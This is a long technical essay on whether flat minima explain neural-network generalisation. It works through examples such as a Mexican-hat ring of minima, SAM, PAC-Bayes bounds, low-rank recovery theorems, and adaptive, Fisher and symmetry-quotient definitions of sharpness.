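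Schliserman and colleagues don't claim that SAM usually does worse, and their results don't show it, because their problems combine a special loss, a special data distribution and chosen settings. On real images SAM often does better. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026), a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps reached 85.0% test accuracy with SAM and 75.2% with SGD, though SAM used about twice the computation. The lower bounds do rule out a general proof that seeking flatness improves generalisation, even for convex losses.

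### Logistic loss rewards confidence with flatness

With logistic loss, flat solutions that generalise badly need no exotic construction. Suppose that a classifier outputs a number f(x) and predicts the label 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin m = y·f(x) is then positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its second derivative with respect to the output is

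e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))².

If a classifier gets every training label right, multiplying its outputs by a number c > 1 raises every margin without changing any predicted label. As c grows, the training loss and its curvature both shrink towards zero. The loss never reaches zero, so its "minimum" lies at infinity, and the loss becomes flat around every such classifier as c increases.

In the table's example, the classifier has a margin of c on every training example. It gets 5% of new examples wrong, with a margin of −c on those and c on the rest.

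| c | Curvature per training example | Training loss | Test loss | Error rate on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.257 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 5% |

Between c = 5 and c = 10, the curvature falls by a factor of about 146 while the test loss nearly doubles. The increase comes from the misclassified examples, whose loss grows roughly in proportion to c. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) finds a similar effect in two-layer networks trained on MNIST, where scaling up the final weights raised the test loss.

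A bad classifier can easily be flatter than a good one. Suppose a linear classifier w1x1 + w2x2 is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and label 1, and the true label is always the sign of x1. The weights (5, 0) classify every new example correctly, and the trace of the Hessian is 0.013. The weights (0, 10) use only x2. If x2 is unrelated to x1, they are right half the time, yet the trace is only 0.00009. At equal confidence, (5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same trace, so the bad classifier is again flatter only because its weights are larger.

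Scaling up a network's weights also makes its outputs more sensitive to small changes in those weights, which by itself would make the minimum sharper. With one active unit and weights a and w, the output is a·w on an input of 1. If both weights are √m, the trace is 2m times the curvature above. It peaks at about 0.45 near m = 1.5, then falls to 0.066 at m = 5 and 0.0009 at m = 10, because the exponential decay in curvature eventually outweighs the growth in 2m.

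Morosini and colleagues prove a general version for the main part of the Hessian, which leaves out the second derivatives of the outputs. If every training example is correctly classified with a margin of at least γ and the outputs' sensitivity to the weights stays bounded, the largest eigenvalue of this part is at most a constant times e^(−γ). In their small networks on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose early in training and then fell. Predictions did not always improve during the fall, since the networks' confidence on test images sometimes matched their accuracy less well as training went on.

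Weight decay gives a direct test because it keeps weights small, which limits the model's confidence. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) predicted that weight decay would lead to sharper solutions that generalise better, and found this in several models. Logistic regression on MNIST is the cleanest case because its loss is convex and so has no separate minima. As weight decay rose from 0 to 0.0005, accuracy on held-out images rose from 93.48% to 94.08%, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose from 12.3 to 15.8.

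The effect was much larger in a 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised held-out accuracy from 73.12% to 77.36%, while sharpness, measured as the root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, rose about 60-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.003. Both versions had fitted almost all the training data. Sharpness might still be informative when comparing networks trained with the same weight decay, but across different amounts of weight decay it seems mostly to reflect how confident the networks are.

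### Where flatness still limits overfitting

*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* studies this problem in networks with a single input. The n training inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and can have any labels, even random ones. With about one unit per point, a two-layer network can output M at every point labelled 1 and −M at every point labelled −1, with nearly straight lines in between.

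If the two layers share the scale of the function suitably, the squared gradient of the output is at most of order n²M + 1. The curvature of the loss contributes a factor of e^(−M), so the largest eigenvalue is at most of order

(n²M + 1)e^(−M).

For ten points, this expression is about 0.05 at M = 10 and 0.000004 at M = 20. If the labels are coin flips, fresh labels at the same inputs differ from the network's predictions half of the time, so its test loss at M = 20 is about 10, compared with 0.69 for always predicting zero. With the squared loss, however, every solution in this kind of network that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp.

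Flatness still restricts the function where the network is unsure. For a threshold t, call a training point uncertain if the output there lies between −t and t, and let n_t be the number of such points. The paper proves that

1 + 2∫|f″(x)|h(x)dx ≤ (n/n_t) · (λ + 2aL)/s(t).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, L is the training loss, the inputs lie between −a and a (with a at least 1), and s(t) is the curvature of the logistic loss at margin t. The integral measures the total change in the slope of f, with a weight h(x) that is largest in the middle of the uncertain points and falls towards the outermost ones. A flat solution therefore cannot zigzag much between its leftmost and rightmost uncertain points. But the factor 1/s(t) is about 5 for t = 1, 150 for t = 5 and 22,000 for t = 10, so the restriction weakens quickly as we raise t to count points with larger margins as uncertain.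 It does not apply to the overfitting network, because that network has no uncertain points.

To exclude that network, the paper assumes that the test loss approaches the best possible value as the data grow, however slowly. Flatness then makes it approach faster. Within the region where the true rule is uncertain, the excess test loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, so 32 times as much data cuts the bound to about a quarter. This rate is close to the best possible for the class of functions, and it holds for networks of any width. The theorem also requires bounded outputs and a training loss in the region no higher than that of the true rule. The faster rate is a real benefit of flatness, but the theorem cannot explain why the network generalises at all, because its proof assumes that the network does so to some extent. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef,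 2025) similarly finds that its own flatness measure, based on a soft version of the Hessian's rank, gives reliable estimates for models that are not overly confident.

Gradient descent can reach the flat overfitting solutions, but it usually didn't in the paper's experiments. With 10 points, coin-flip labels and a step size of 1, a network with 20 units came close to fitting every label over 100,000 steps, and the largest eigenvalue fell towards zero. With 80 to 400 points and 400 units, training from random weights settled on finite functions, even with small steps. This is probably because the network has to pass through sharper regions, where gradient descent with a fixed step size becomes unstable, before its confidence flattens the surface.

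The result changed when training started on the far side of those regions. A network trained on 80 points began with outputs that already matched every noisy label at a margin of about 5 or 10, and gradient descent increased the margins further, though very slowly. Large steps can therefore lead to low curvature by making the function smoother or by making its predictions more confident, depending partly on the starting weights.

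## When does flatness provably lead to good generalisation?

Flatness provably leads to low test loss in several models, but every such theorem also makes assumptions about the training examples or the true rule. The minima on the Mexican-hat ring are equally flat, but their test loss ranges from 0 to 2, so a guarantee that covered all of them would have to allow a test loss of 2. A useful theorem therefore needs an assumption that the ring violates.

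### A bound for noisy weights

The most general argument for flat minima uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the test loss of a network after random noise has changed its weights. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) gives one of the most basic forms:

noisy test loss ≤ noisy training loss + (KL + ln(1/δ) + Ψ)/λ

- The noisy training loss is the average training loss once the noise is in the weights. It is low at a flat minimum.
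- KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the noisy weights are from a prior, which is a distribution over weights chosen without looking at the training data. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the prior is centred at zero, KL is |w|²/(2σ²).
- δ is the probability that the bound fails, for example 0.05.
- λ is a positive number fixed in advance, and Ψ reflects how far the training loss on n examples tends to stray from the test loss. For losses between 0 and B, the best λ reduces everything after the noisy training loss to B·√((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which shrinks as n grows.

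Adding more noise to the weights lowers the bound's KL term but usually raises the noisy training loss. A flat minimum tolerates more noise, so it can have a better bound than a sharp minimum with weights of the same size. But flatness helps with only one of the bound's two main terms. For this reason, *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) and the thesis *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) both argue that sharpness controls a network's capacity only in combination with something like the norm of its weights.

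To apply the bound to the ring, we need training and test examples from the same source. Suppose each of the two inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the true rule is y = x1. A single training example has x1 = x2 half of the time, and the training loss is then the Mexican-hat surface. The bound requires a limited loss, so cap each squared error at 9, which the noise almost never reaches. For σ = 0.1, the terms are:

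| Minimum | Noisy training loss | KL | Noisy test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.04 | 50 | 0.04 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 0.04 | 50 | 0.54 |
| (0, 1) | 0.04 | 50 | 2.04 |

Rotation changes neither the noise nor the prior, so every point on the ring gets the same bound. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all weights at once, so this one has to be loose enough to cover (0, 1). With δ = 0.05 it is about 46, which is useless because no loss can exceed 9. More examples would tighten it, but the part that depends on n falls below 1 only at about 2,100 examples. The ring would almost certainly have disappeared well before then, because any example with x1 ≠ x2 leaves only weights that match the rule, and the chance that ten examples all have x1 = x2 is 1 in 1,024.

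A different prior can break the tie. If we centre it on the starting weights (0.3, 0.1), KL is about 23 at (0.949, 0.316), where gradient descent ends, and 45 at (0, 1). But this difference comes from distance to the starting point, not from flatness. Similarly, in the linear regression with solutions (1 + t, 1 − t), a prior centred at zero gives a KL of 100 at (1, 1), 200 at (2, 0) and 1,700 at (5, −3), while the noisy training loss is the same at all three. This prior would also favour the ReLU network that computes the rule over the one that memorises, because the network that computes the rule has much smaller weights.

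The bound that Foret and colleagues use to motivate SAM is a variant of this one that replaces the noisy training loss with the highest training loss within a radius ρ. The best width for the prior depends on the final weights, which aren't known in advance, so the proof uses a series of preset widths and divides δ among them. It also assumes that adding noise to the final weights does not lower the test loss. The bad minima on the ring satisfy this assumption, because noise raises the test loss by the same 0.04 everywhere on the ring.

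Another approach is to prove that training only reaches good minima. *On Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks based on Loss Surface Implicit Regularization* (Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) shows that a noisy form of gradient descent tends to stay near minima of the expected (test) loss. The result requires enough training examples and a test loss that is roughly convex around those minima. On the ring, the test loss has minima only at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a result that placed training near them would rule out the bad solutions, whatever their flatness.

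### When the flattest solution is the sparsest

Flatness does pick out the right solution in a slightly larger version of the ring model. Let the model be w1²x1 + w2²x2 + w3²x3, write p for the squared weights, and let all inputs be 1 or −1. By the formula for the trace at a perfect fit, the sharpness is

8(p1 + p2 + p3).

The flattest solution is therefore the one with the smallest sum of coefficients. Statisticians often minimise this sum, using a method called the Lasso, because doing so tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. In the original two-weight model, the training example (1, 1) with label 1 forces p1 + p2 = 1. Every minimum therefore has the same sum, so all the minima are equally flat.

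Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), both with label 1. A perfect fit requires p1 = 1 and p2 = p3, so the solutions are p = (1, t, t) for any t ≥ 0.

| t | Trace of the Hessian | Test loss if y = x1 | Test loss if y = x1 + x2 + x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 0 |

If the true rule is y = x1, the flattest solution is exactly right. But the rule y = x1 + x2 + x3 gives the same two labels, and under that rule the flattest solution has a test loss of 2. The flattest solution generalises well here only if most of the true coefficients are zero.

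*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) proves a large-scale version for a closely related model that also allows negative coefficients. The model is trained with label noise, where SGD adds fresh random noise to the labels at each step. After the model has fitted the data, this noise makes the weights drift towards a lower trace. If only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, on the order of κ ln d random examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if both methods start in the regime where the model is nearly linear in its weights. With 5 nonzero coefficients out of 10,000, this is roughly 46 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (2022) studies the version with nonnegative coefficients, and its proof requires that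 some nonnegative solution fits the data and that the data single out sparse solutions.

### Low-rank matrices

The best-developed theorems are about matrices, where a low-rank matrix is the counterpart of a sparse list. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which measure the matrix's size along separate directions. The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm. Minimising it tends to give a low rank, much as the Lasso tends to give zeros.

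Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, consider an unknown matrix M with d1 rows, d2 columns and rank r. The training data are m measurements, each a weighted sum of M's entries. The model is a product LRᵀ, whose inner dimension can be arbitrarily large, so many different matrices fit the data perfectly. For square matrices, their flat solutions are those with the lowest trace of the Hessian. (For other shapes they weight the two factors differently.)

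The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. If the measurements reveal the whole matrix, the sharpness at a perfect fit is proportional to |L|² + |R|², the sum of all the squared weights.
2. Many pairs L and R have the same product X. The smallest possible |L|² + |R|² among them is twice the nuclear norm of X.
3. Random measurements preserve the size of every low-rank matrix up to a small factor, provided there are enough of them. This is the restricted isometry property. It keeps the sharpness close to the formula in step 1, and it makes M the only matrix that fits the data with the lowest sharpness.

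If the weights in the measurements are independent Gaussian numbers, then with high probability every flat solution recovers M exactly once the number of measurements, m, is at least a constant times r(d1 + d2). For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, which has 10,000 entries, that is a constant times 400. The result also covers a two-layer network that squares its hidden signals and has fixed output weights. When each measurement reveals just one entry of M, Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, though their experiments suggest that recovery is exact in this case too.

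*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to products of any number of matrices. With K layers and measurements that have the restricted isometry property, the lowest trace for a product X is approximately proportional to its nuclear norm raised to the power 2(K − 1)/K. This grows with the nuclear norm at every depth above one, so the flattest solutions still have nearly the smallest nuclear norm. In one experiment, the task was to recover a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3 from 600 measurements. SGD with label noise lowered the trace and the nuclear norm together, and its test loss fell drastically, while ordinary SGD ended with a much higher test loss. Choosing the matrix that fits the measurements with the smallest sum of squared entries would also have failed, since the paper's formula puts its expected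 test loss at 83% of the loss from predicting zero.

The preference for low rank comes from the measurements as much as from flatness, and the ring violates the assumption about measurements. In its matrix version, the only measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the label is 1. With two layers, the flattest solutions are all the symmetric matrices with this diagonal sum and no negative eigenvalues. They include diag(1, 0), diag(0, 1) and diag(½, ½), so the flattest solutions no longer need to have low rank. With three layers, Gatmiry and colleagues' formula for one measurement gives a Hessian trace of 6 for diag(1, 0) and about 4.8 for diag(½, ½). The matrix that spreads its size evenly is therefore flatter, which is the opposite of what the recovery theorems need.

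*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a nonlinear two-layer network whose output weights are all 1 and whose activation function can be, for example, z³ + z. It assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent. The paper proves that all the hidden units respond identically to each training example at every flattest minimum. It also proves that SGD with label noise reaches such a minimum from any starting point if the steps are small enough, a stronger guarantee than most results of this kind provide.

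However, the theorem only describes the network's responses to the training examples. Suppose the network has a single unit, and the training set is one example with input (1, 0) and label 2. For every s, the weights (1, s) fit this example perfectly, since 1³ + 1 = 2, and all these minima are equally flat. But on the new input (0, 1), the network predicts 0 if s = 0 and 2³ + 2 = 10 if s = 2. The minima form a straight valley, as in linear regression, and a simple set of features is not enough to bound the test loss.

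### A 2026 theorem for neural networks

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, have the most ambitious recent result. They study two-layer networks without biases, with ReLU and similar activations, trained on d Gaussian inputs of dimension d. The label depends on only a few directions in the input space. Scaling up a unit's incoming weights and shrinking its output weight to compensate can change the flatness without changing the function the network computes, so they compare networks by the flattest version of each.

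Their first theorem concerns networks that fit the data with hidden weights nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. With ReLU activations and n examples, these networks have at least √n times the lowest possible sharpness, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100.

The second theorem shows that solutions have low test loss if they spread the output evenly across the network's m units, with every output weight at most about 1/m. The expected squared error is the average squared label, plus the average squared prediction, minus twice the average product of label and prediction. Small output weights keep the squared prediction from exceeding the squared label. A perfect fit makes the average product equal to the average squared label on the training examples, and the product should be nearly the same on new ones, so the terms almost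 cancel. The theorem requires very little label noise and a true rule that a network of this kind can approximate closely. With more noise, every interpolating solution becomes about as sharp as the bad ones.

Vardhan and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as showing that the flattest solutions always generalise. For ReLU, a solution that uses a single unit pointing in the right direction can be as flat as one that uses many, so the condition on the output weights is stricter than having the lowest trace. More importantly, they acknowledge that their theorems hold with high probability for one given network, not for all the flattest networks at once. Because training chooses the hidden weights after seeing the examples, the inference from those examples to new ones can fail.

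Vardhan and colleagues argue that Gaussian inputs rule out the memorising ReLU network and that their results extend to networks with biases, but this seems wrong. With 100 Gaussian inputs of dimension 100, the dot product of an input with itself is about 100, while its dot product with any other input is usually between −20 and 20. A unit that has one training input as its weights and switches on only when the dot product exceeds 50 is therefore off for almost every other input, so the memorising network still reaches the lowest possible trace and predicts zero nearly everywhere.

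*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) uses the same kind of unit for inputs on a sphere. For n examples with any labels between −D and D, a network with biases and at most n units can fit every label while keeping the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at or below 1 + (D² + 2)/n. With 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, this bound is 1.003, even if the labels are random. On a line, a ReLU unit cannot isolate a point in the middle, because it also switches on for every point to one side. This fits the earlier result that one-input networks are sharp under the squared loss when they fit noisy labels exactly.

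The claim is more plausible for networks without biases, because Wen and colleagues proved a similar result for all the flattest minima of such networks. In the experiments of Vardhan and colleagues, which used random hidden weights and 500 examples, flatter solutions mostly had a lower test loss. Two exceptions were ReLU with a single relevant direction, and a rule that involved 50 of the 100 input dimensions and that a two-layer network could not approximate well.

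Their paper also argues more generally that a bound covering every interpolating solution below some level of sharpness can't guarantee a low test loss if that level is high enough to include solutions with high test loss. On a surface where all the minima are equally flat, any level that includes the good minima also includes the bad ones.

### Flat in the weights, smooth in the inputs

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, explain why flatness might help without assuming that the truth is sparse or low-rank. Most networks begin by multiplying the input x by a weight matrix W. A small change to W and a small change to x therefore affect the output through the same product, Wx. If g is the gradient of the output f with respect to Wx, the chain rule gives

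gradient with respect to W = gxᵀ, with length |g||x|

gradient with respect to x = Wᵀg, with length at most ‖W‖|g|,

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Dividing one by the other, the slope of f in the inputs is at most ‖W‖/|x| times its slope in the first-layer weights. At a perfect fit, the trace is twice the average squared slope in all the weights. So

average squared input slope ≤ ‖W‖²/(2 · smallest |x|²) × trace.

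A network at a flat minimum with moderate first-layer weights therefore changes its predictions slowly around the training examples. If new inputs lie close to training inputs, and the true rule also changes slowly, the network's predictions should be nearly right. To turn this into a bound on test loss, Ma and Ying assume that all but a small fraction of new inputs lie within a small distance of a training input, and that the slope in the weights doesn't rise too much nearby.

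The factor ‖W‖² matters because it can differ greatly between networks with the same trace. In the ReLU example with 30 inputs, the memorising network and the four-unit network have the same trace, but ‖W‖² is roughly 1,300 for the first and 22 for the second. Their input slopes at the training examples are 5.5 and 1.4. Ma and Ying note that rescaling a ReLU network can make ‖W‖ arbitrarily large, but they argue that SGD keeps the layers balanced. In their network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, ‖W‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000. Slopes with respect to the weights and the inputs were also strongly correlated across the solutions SGD found, both in this network and in a larger one trained on CIFAR-10.

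On the ring, smoothness doesn't separate the best minimum from the worst. The slope in the inputs is (w1², w2²), which has length 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). This length is smallest at the diagonal point, where it is 0.707, so preferring smooth functions would give the right answer only if y is the average of the inputs. The assumption about distance also fails, because the new input (1, −1) is 2 away from the training input (1, 1), far enough for a function with slope 1 to go from 1 to −1.

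New inputs are also far from the training data in the ReLU example. With 100 training examples, a typical new input differs from the nearest one in about 8 of its 30 coordinates. The distance between them is then about 5.7, slightly more than the new input's distance from the origin. Ma and Ying expect their bound to work best when the data lie near low-dimensional surfaces, where a moderate number of examples can cover most of the space. Natural images may well lie near such surfaces.

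## Would a better definition of flatness tell the minima apart?

A better definition can distinguish the minima on the Mexican-hat ring. But if it uses only the training loss, it cannot rank them correctly both when y = x1 and when y is the average of the inputs, because the training loss is the same in both cases. The difficulty on the ring is that many functions share one sharpness value. Most of the proposed definitions answer a different objection, raised in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), which proves that a single function in a ReLU network can have many sharpness values.

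### One function with many sharpness values

Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU unit doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight undoes the change. More generally, a two-layer ReLU network without biases makes the same prediction on every input if we multiply all its first-layer weights by any positive number α and divide its second-layer weights by α.

Suppose a single unit with the prediction a·relu(wx) is trained on the input 1 with label 1. Every positive pair (a, w) with aw = 1 fits this example, and all these pairs compute the same function. The trace of the Hessian is 2(a² + w²).

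| a | w | Trace of the Hessian | Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 100 |

*On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) studies the same curve of minima and calls those near (1, 1) flat and those near the axes sharp. All of these minima have the same test loss. Dinh and colleagues prove that, from any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, rescaling can push the Hessian's largest eigenvalue above any chosen number.

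An older measure has the opposite problem, since it can make all of a network's minima equally flat, whatever functions they compute. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays about the same, and Dinh and colleagues take the volume of this region as the measure. They prove that this volume is infinite around every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. In the example, the loss is below 0.01 between the curves aw = 0.9 and aw = 1.1. The part of this strip between a = 1 and a = 10 has an area of 0.46, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area again, so the total is infinite.

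The table is weaker evidence against the flatness explanation than it may look. Rescaling can make a good function's minimum as sharp as we like, so sharp minima can generalise well. But rescaling cannot bring the trace below 4 in this example, and every function has its own lowest trace. One can still hold that the flattest minima generalise, and refuting that requires an example like the ring.

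Dinh and colleagues also consider more general changes of coordinates for the weights, which can make any minimum on the ring flatter or sharper than the others. We can describe each point near the ring by its angle θ and a number t, with r² − 1 = g(θ)t for some positive function g. The loss becomes g(θ)²t², and the trace of its Hessian on the ring is 2g(θ)². If g is 1 at (1, 0) and 10 at (0, 1), the trace is 2 at the first minimum and 200 at the second. Swapping the two values of g reverses the ranking, and neither choice changes any prediction.

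### Shifts in proportion to the weights

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues) describes adaptive sharpness as the most prominent repair to the definition of flatness. Adaptive sharpness scales each weight's allowed shift by the weight's size. In terms of curvature, it multiplies each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of the corresponding weight and sums the products. For the single ReLU unit, this gives a² · 2w² + w² · 2a² = 4a²w², which is 4 in every row of the table.

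On the ring, the diagonal entries are 8w1² and 8w2², so adaptive sharpness is

8(w1⁴ + w2⁴).

It therefore does break the tie. The next table also has a column for a version with different weight axes.

| Minimum | Adaptive sharpness | Adaptive sharpness, axes turned by 45° | Test loss if y = x1 | Test loss if y = (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.949, 0.316) | 6.56 | 5.44 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
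| (0.8, 0.6) | 4.31 | 7.69 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 8 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If y is the average of the inputs, adaptive sharpness is exactly 4 plus 8 times the test loss. Someone who studied only such problems would find a perfect correlation and might well conclude that adaptive sharpness explains generalisation. If y = x1, adaptive sharpness is lower at the diagonal than at the perfect solution, and it is the same at the best and worst minima.

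Adaptive sharpness is lowest on the diagonal because of the choice of axes. Suppose we train u = (w1 + w2)/√2 and v = (w1 − w2)/√2 instead of w1 and w2. The loss is (u² + v² − 1)², which has the same ring of minima, and the model can represent the same functions. But adaptive sharpness is now 8(u⁴ + v⁴), which is lowest at the points that were (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original coordinates.

An advantage of adaptive sharpness is that rescaling an input does not change it. Its value therefore stays at 8 at both ends when the ring is stretched slightly, even though that stretching moved the flattest minimum from the worst solution to the best.

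The effect of adaptive sharpness is less clear for the ReLU networks with biases. For the memorising network that Harwani writes out, with 30 inputs, adaptive sharpness is 1,744, compared with 8 for the four-unit network that computes the rule. But nearly all of the 1,744 comes from the large biases that keep each unit off at every possible input other than its own example. If no other training input agrees with a unit's own example in more than 22 of the 30 places, the unit can switch on at a dot product of 15 instead of 29 and still stay off for the other training inputs. A network of such units has an adaptive sharpness of only 4.3, below the four-unit network's 8, although shrinking the four-unit network's biases lowers its value too, towards 3. So the measure does not reliably separate memorising from learning the rule, though it does better than the largest eigenvalue.

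### Too much invariance

Adaptive sharpness stays the same when we rescale weights but not when we rotate them. Even a measure that stayed the same under every smooth change of weights could not tell the ring's minima apart if it depended only on the training loss near each minimum. If we use the angle θ and s = r² − 1 as the two weights, the loss becomes s², a straight valley with the same shape at every θ, so the measure has the same value at every minimum.

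A better measure of flatness needs a notion of distance that does not come from the weights. Dinh and colleagues suggest measuring a shift in the weights by how much it changes the model's behaviour, but point out that in ReLU networks this distance is zero along the rescaling curves. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) similarly replaces ordinary distance with one defined by the Fisher information matrix. For the squared loss, this matrix is, up to a constant factor, the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights.

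We can test one such definition on the ring by dividing the Hessian by the Fisher matrix and taking the trace. If we compute the Fisher matrix on the training example, the Hessian is twice as large in the one direction in which the loss curves, so the trace is 2 at every minimum. The same cancellation happens in any model that fits its training data perfectly under the squared loss, so the trace depends only on the number of directions in which the loss curves.

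Averaging the Fisher matrix over new inputs brings in information that the training loss lacks, but it still doesn't tell the minima apart. With uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the Fisher matrix has 4w1² and 4w2² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the Hessian's diagonal entries by these and adding the results gives 2 + 2 = 4 at every minimum between the axes. (On the axes, the Fisher matrix has no inverse.) The sum is the same because the model is a linear regression in the squared weights, and in a linear regression neither matrix depends on the weights.

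### Flatness after removing symmetries

Another repair treats all the weights that compute the same function as a single point. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, standardise a network's weights to remove all symmetries, then study how its classification error changes around a solution. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, builds a theory on the same idea. A quotient is the space formed by merging points that a group of symmetries connects. In the quotient, the whole curve aw = 1 from the ReLU example becomes one point, so it has only one sharpness value.

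Miyagawa defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on this smaller space, for a squared loss multiplied by ½. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. When the model fits the data perfectly, quotient flatness equals the average squared length of the prediction's gradient in the quotient.

The only symmetries of this kind in the Mexican-hat model are the sign flips, because rotations change the predictions. Merging the points that sign flips map to each other leaves the quarter of the ring from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Quotient flatness is 4 everywhere on this quarter, half the usual 8 because of the factor of ½.

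Miyagawa's theory also does not cover the ends of this quarter. It requires every symmetry except the trivial one to move every point, but flipping the sign of w2 does not move (1, 0), the perfect solution for y = x1. Miyagawa acknowledges a similar difficulty with networks whose hidden units can be swapped.

Quotient flatness also depends on how we measure length in the quotient, which the definition doesn't specify. With ordinary length, the ring's minima are all equally flat. If we instead measure the length of a small shift relative to the size of each weight, we get half the adaptive sharpness, and the minima on the diagonal come out flattest.

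### From stability to test loss

Miyagawa's main result is a chain of theorems linking training to generalisation. It follows Ma and Ying's argument from flatness to smoothness in the inputs, but every step takes place in the quotient.

1. Suppose that SGD with step size η and batches of B examples is near an interpolating solution. Call the solution stable if one step does not increase the expected squared distance from it, whatever the direction of the deviation.
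2. Quotient flatness at a stable solution is at most 2B/η. For η = 0.1, this is 20 with single examples and 2,000 with batches of 100, so the limit is much looser for large batches.
3. The average squared slope of the predictions in the inputs is at most K times the quotient flatness. The factor K depends on the size of the first-layer weights and of the training inputs, and on how the quotient relates to the first layer.
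4. If most new inputs lie within a distance ε of a training input, the test loss is at most 2νε²(K · flatness + L²) + 4M²δ.

In the last formula, δ is the share of new inputs that are not near any training input. ν is 1 if the other new inputs are spread evenly over the training inputs, and larger if they are spread unevenly. L is the greatest slope of the true rule, and M is an upper limit on the size of both the rule's values and the predictions. The theorem also assumes that the network is exactly linear near each training input.

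Step 2 follows from a short calculation, in which F is the quotient flatness. Averaged over all directions, an SGD step shrinks the squared deviation in proportion to 2ηF, while the step's random part increases it by at least η²F²/B. Stability requires the shrinkage to be at least as large as the increase, so F ≤ 2B/η.

However, the SGD in this theorem takes its steps in the quotient, while ordinary SGD takes them in the original weights. In the ReLU example, the quotient merges (1, 1) with (10, 0.1). But with Miyagawa's loss, the curvature in the original weights is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) with step sizes up to 1, but at (10, 0.1) only with step sizes up to about 0.02. Removing the symmetries gives a cleaner definition of flatness, but it discards these differences in curvature, which help determine where real training can stop.

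The bound on the test loss can't tell the ring's minima apart either. Suppose each coordinate of an input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and y = x1. A quarter of new inputs equal the training input (1, 1), and the others are at least 2 away from it. With small neighbourhoods, δ is ¾ and the last term of the bound is 3. With neighbourhoods large enough to reach any other input, the first term is at least 8. Both terms exceed 2, the test loss of the worst minimum on the ring.

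Miyagawa checked the bounds on small ReLU networks with four inputs and 25 training examples. All 11 stable combinations of step size and batch size satisfied the limit on flatness, and all 28 networks that fitted the data had a test loss well below the bound. The test inputs in the test-loss experiment came from within 0.15 of the training inputs, so the condition on distance was met by design. These checks confirm the inequalities but provide little evidence about whether quotient flatness predicts which networks generalise.

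### Counting the flat directions

Some researchers count the flat directions at a minimum instead of measuring how steep the walls of the valley are. Writers on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two sites for discussing AI safety, have debated this idea as "basin broadness". The post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* connects a broad basin to a Hessian of low rank, one with few nonzero eigenvalues. The rank is low when the gradients of the predictions on different training examples overlap, which can happen when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs.

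On the ring, the rank is 1 at every minimum, but counting steep directions works rather well for the ReLU networks with 30 inputs. With 1,000 training examples, the memorising network has 1,000 steep directions, one for each example. The four-unit network has at most 116, because the gradients of the examples that share a unit lie in a 29-dimensional space. With only 100 examples, both networks would normally have 100 steep directions, so the four-unit network has fewer only when there is more data.

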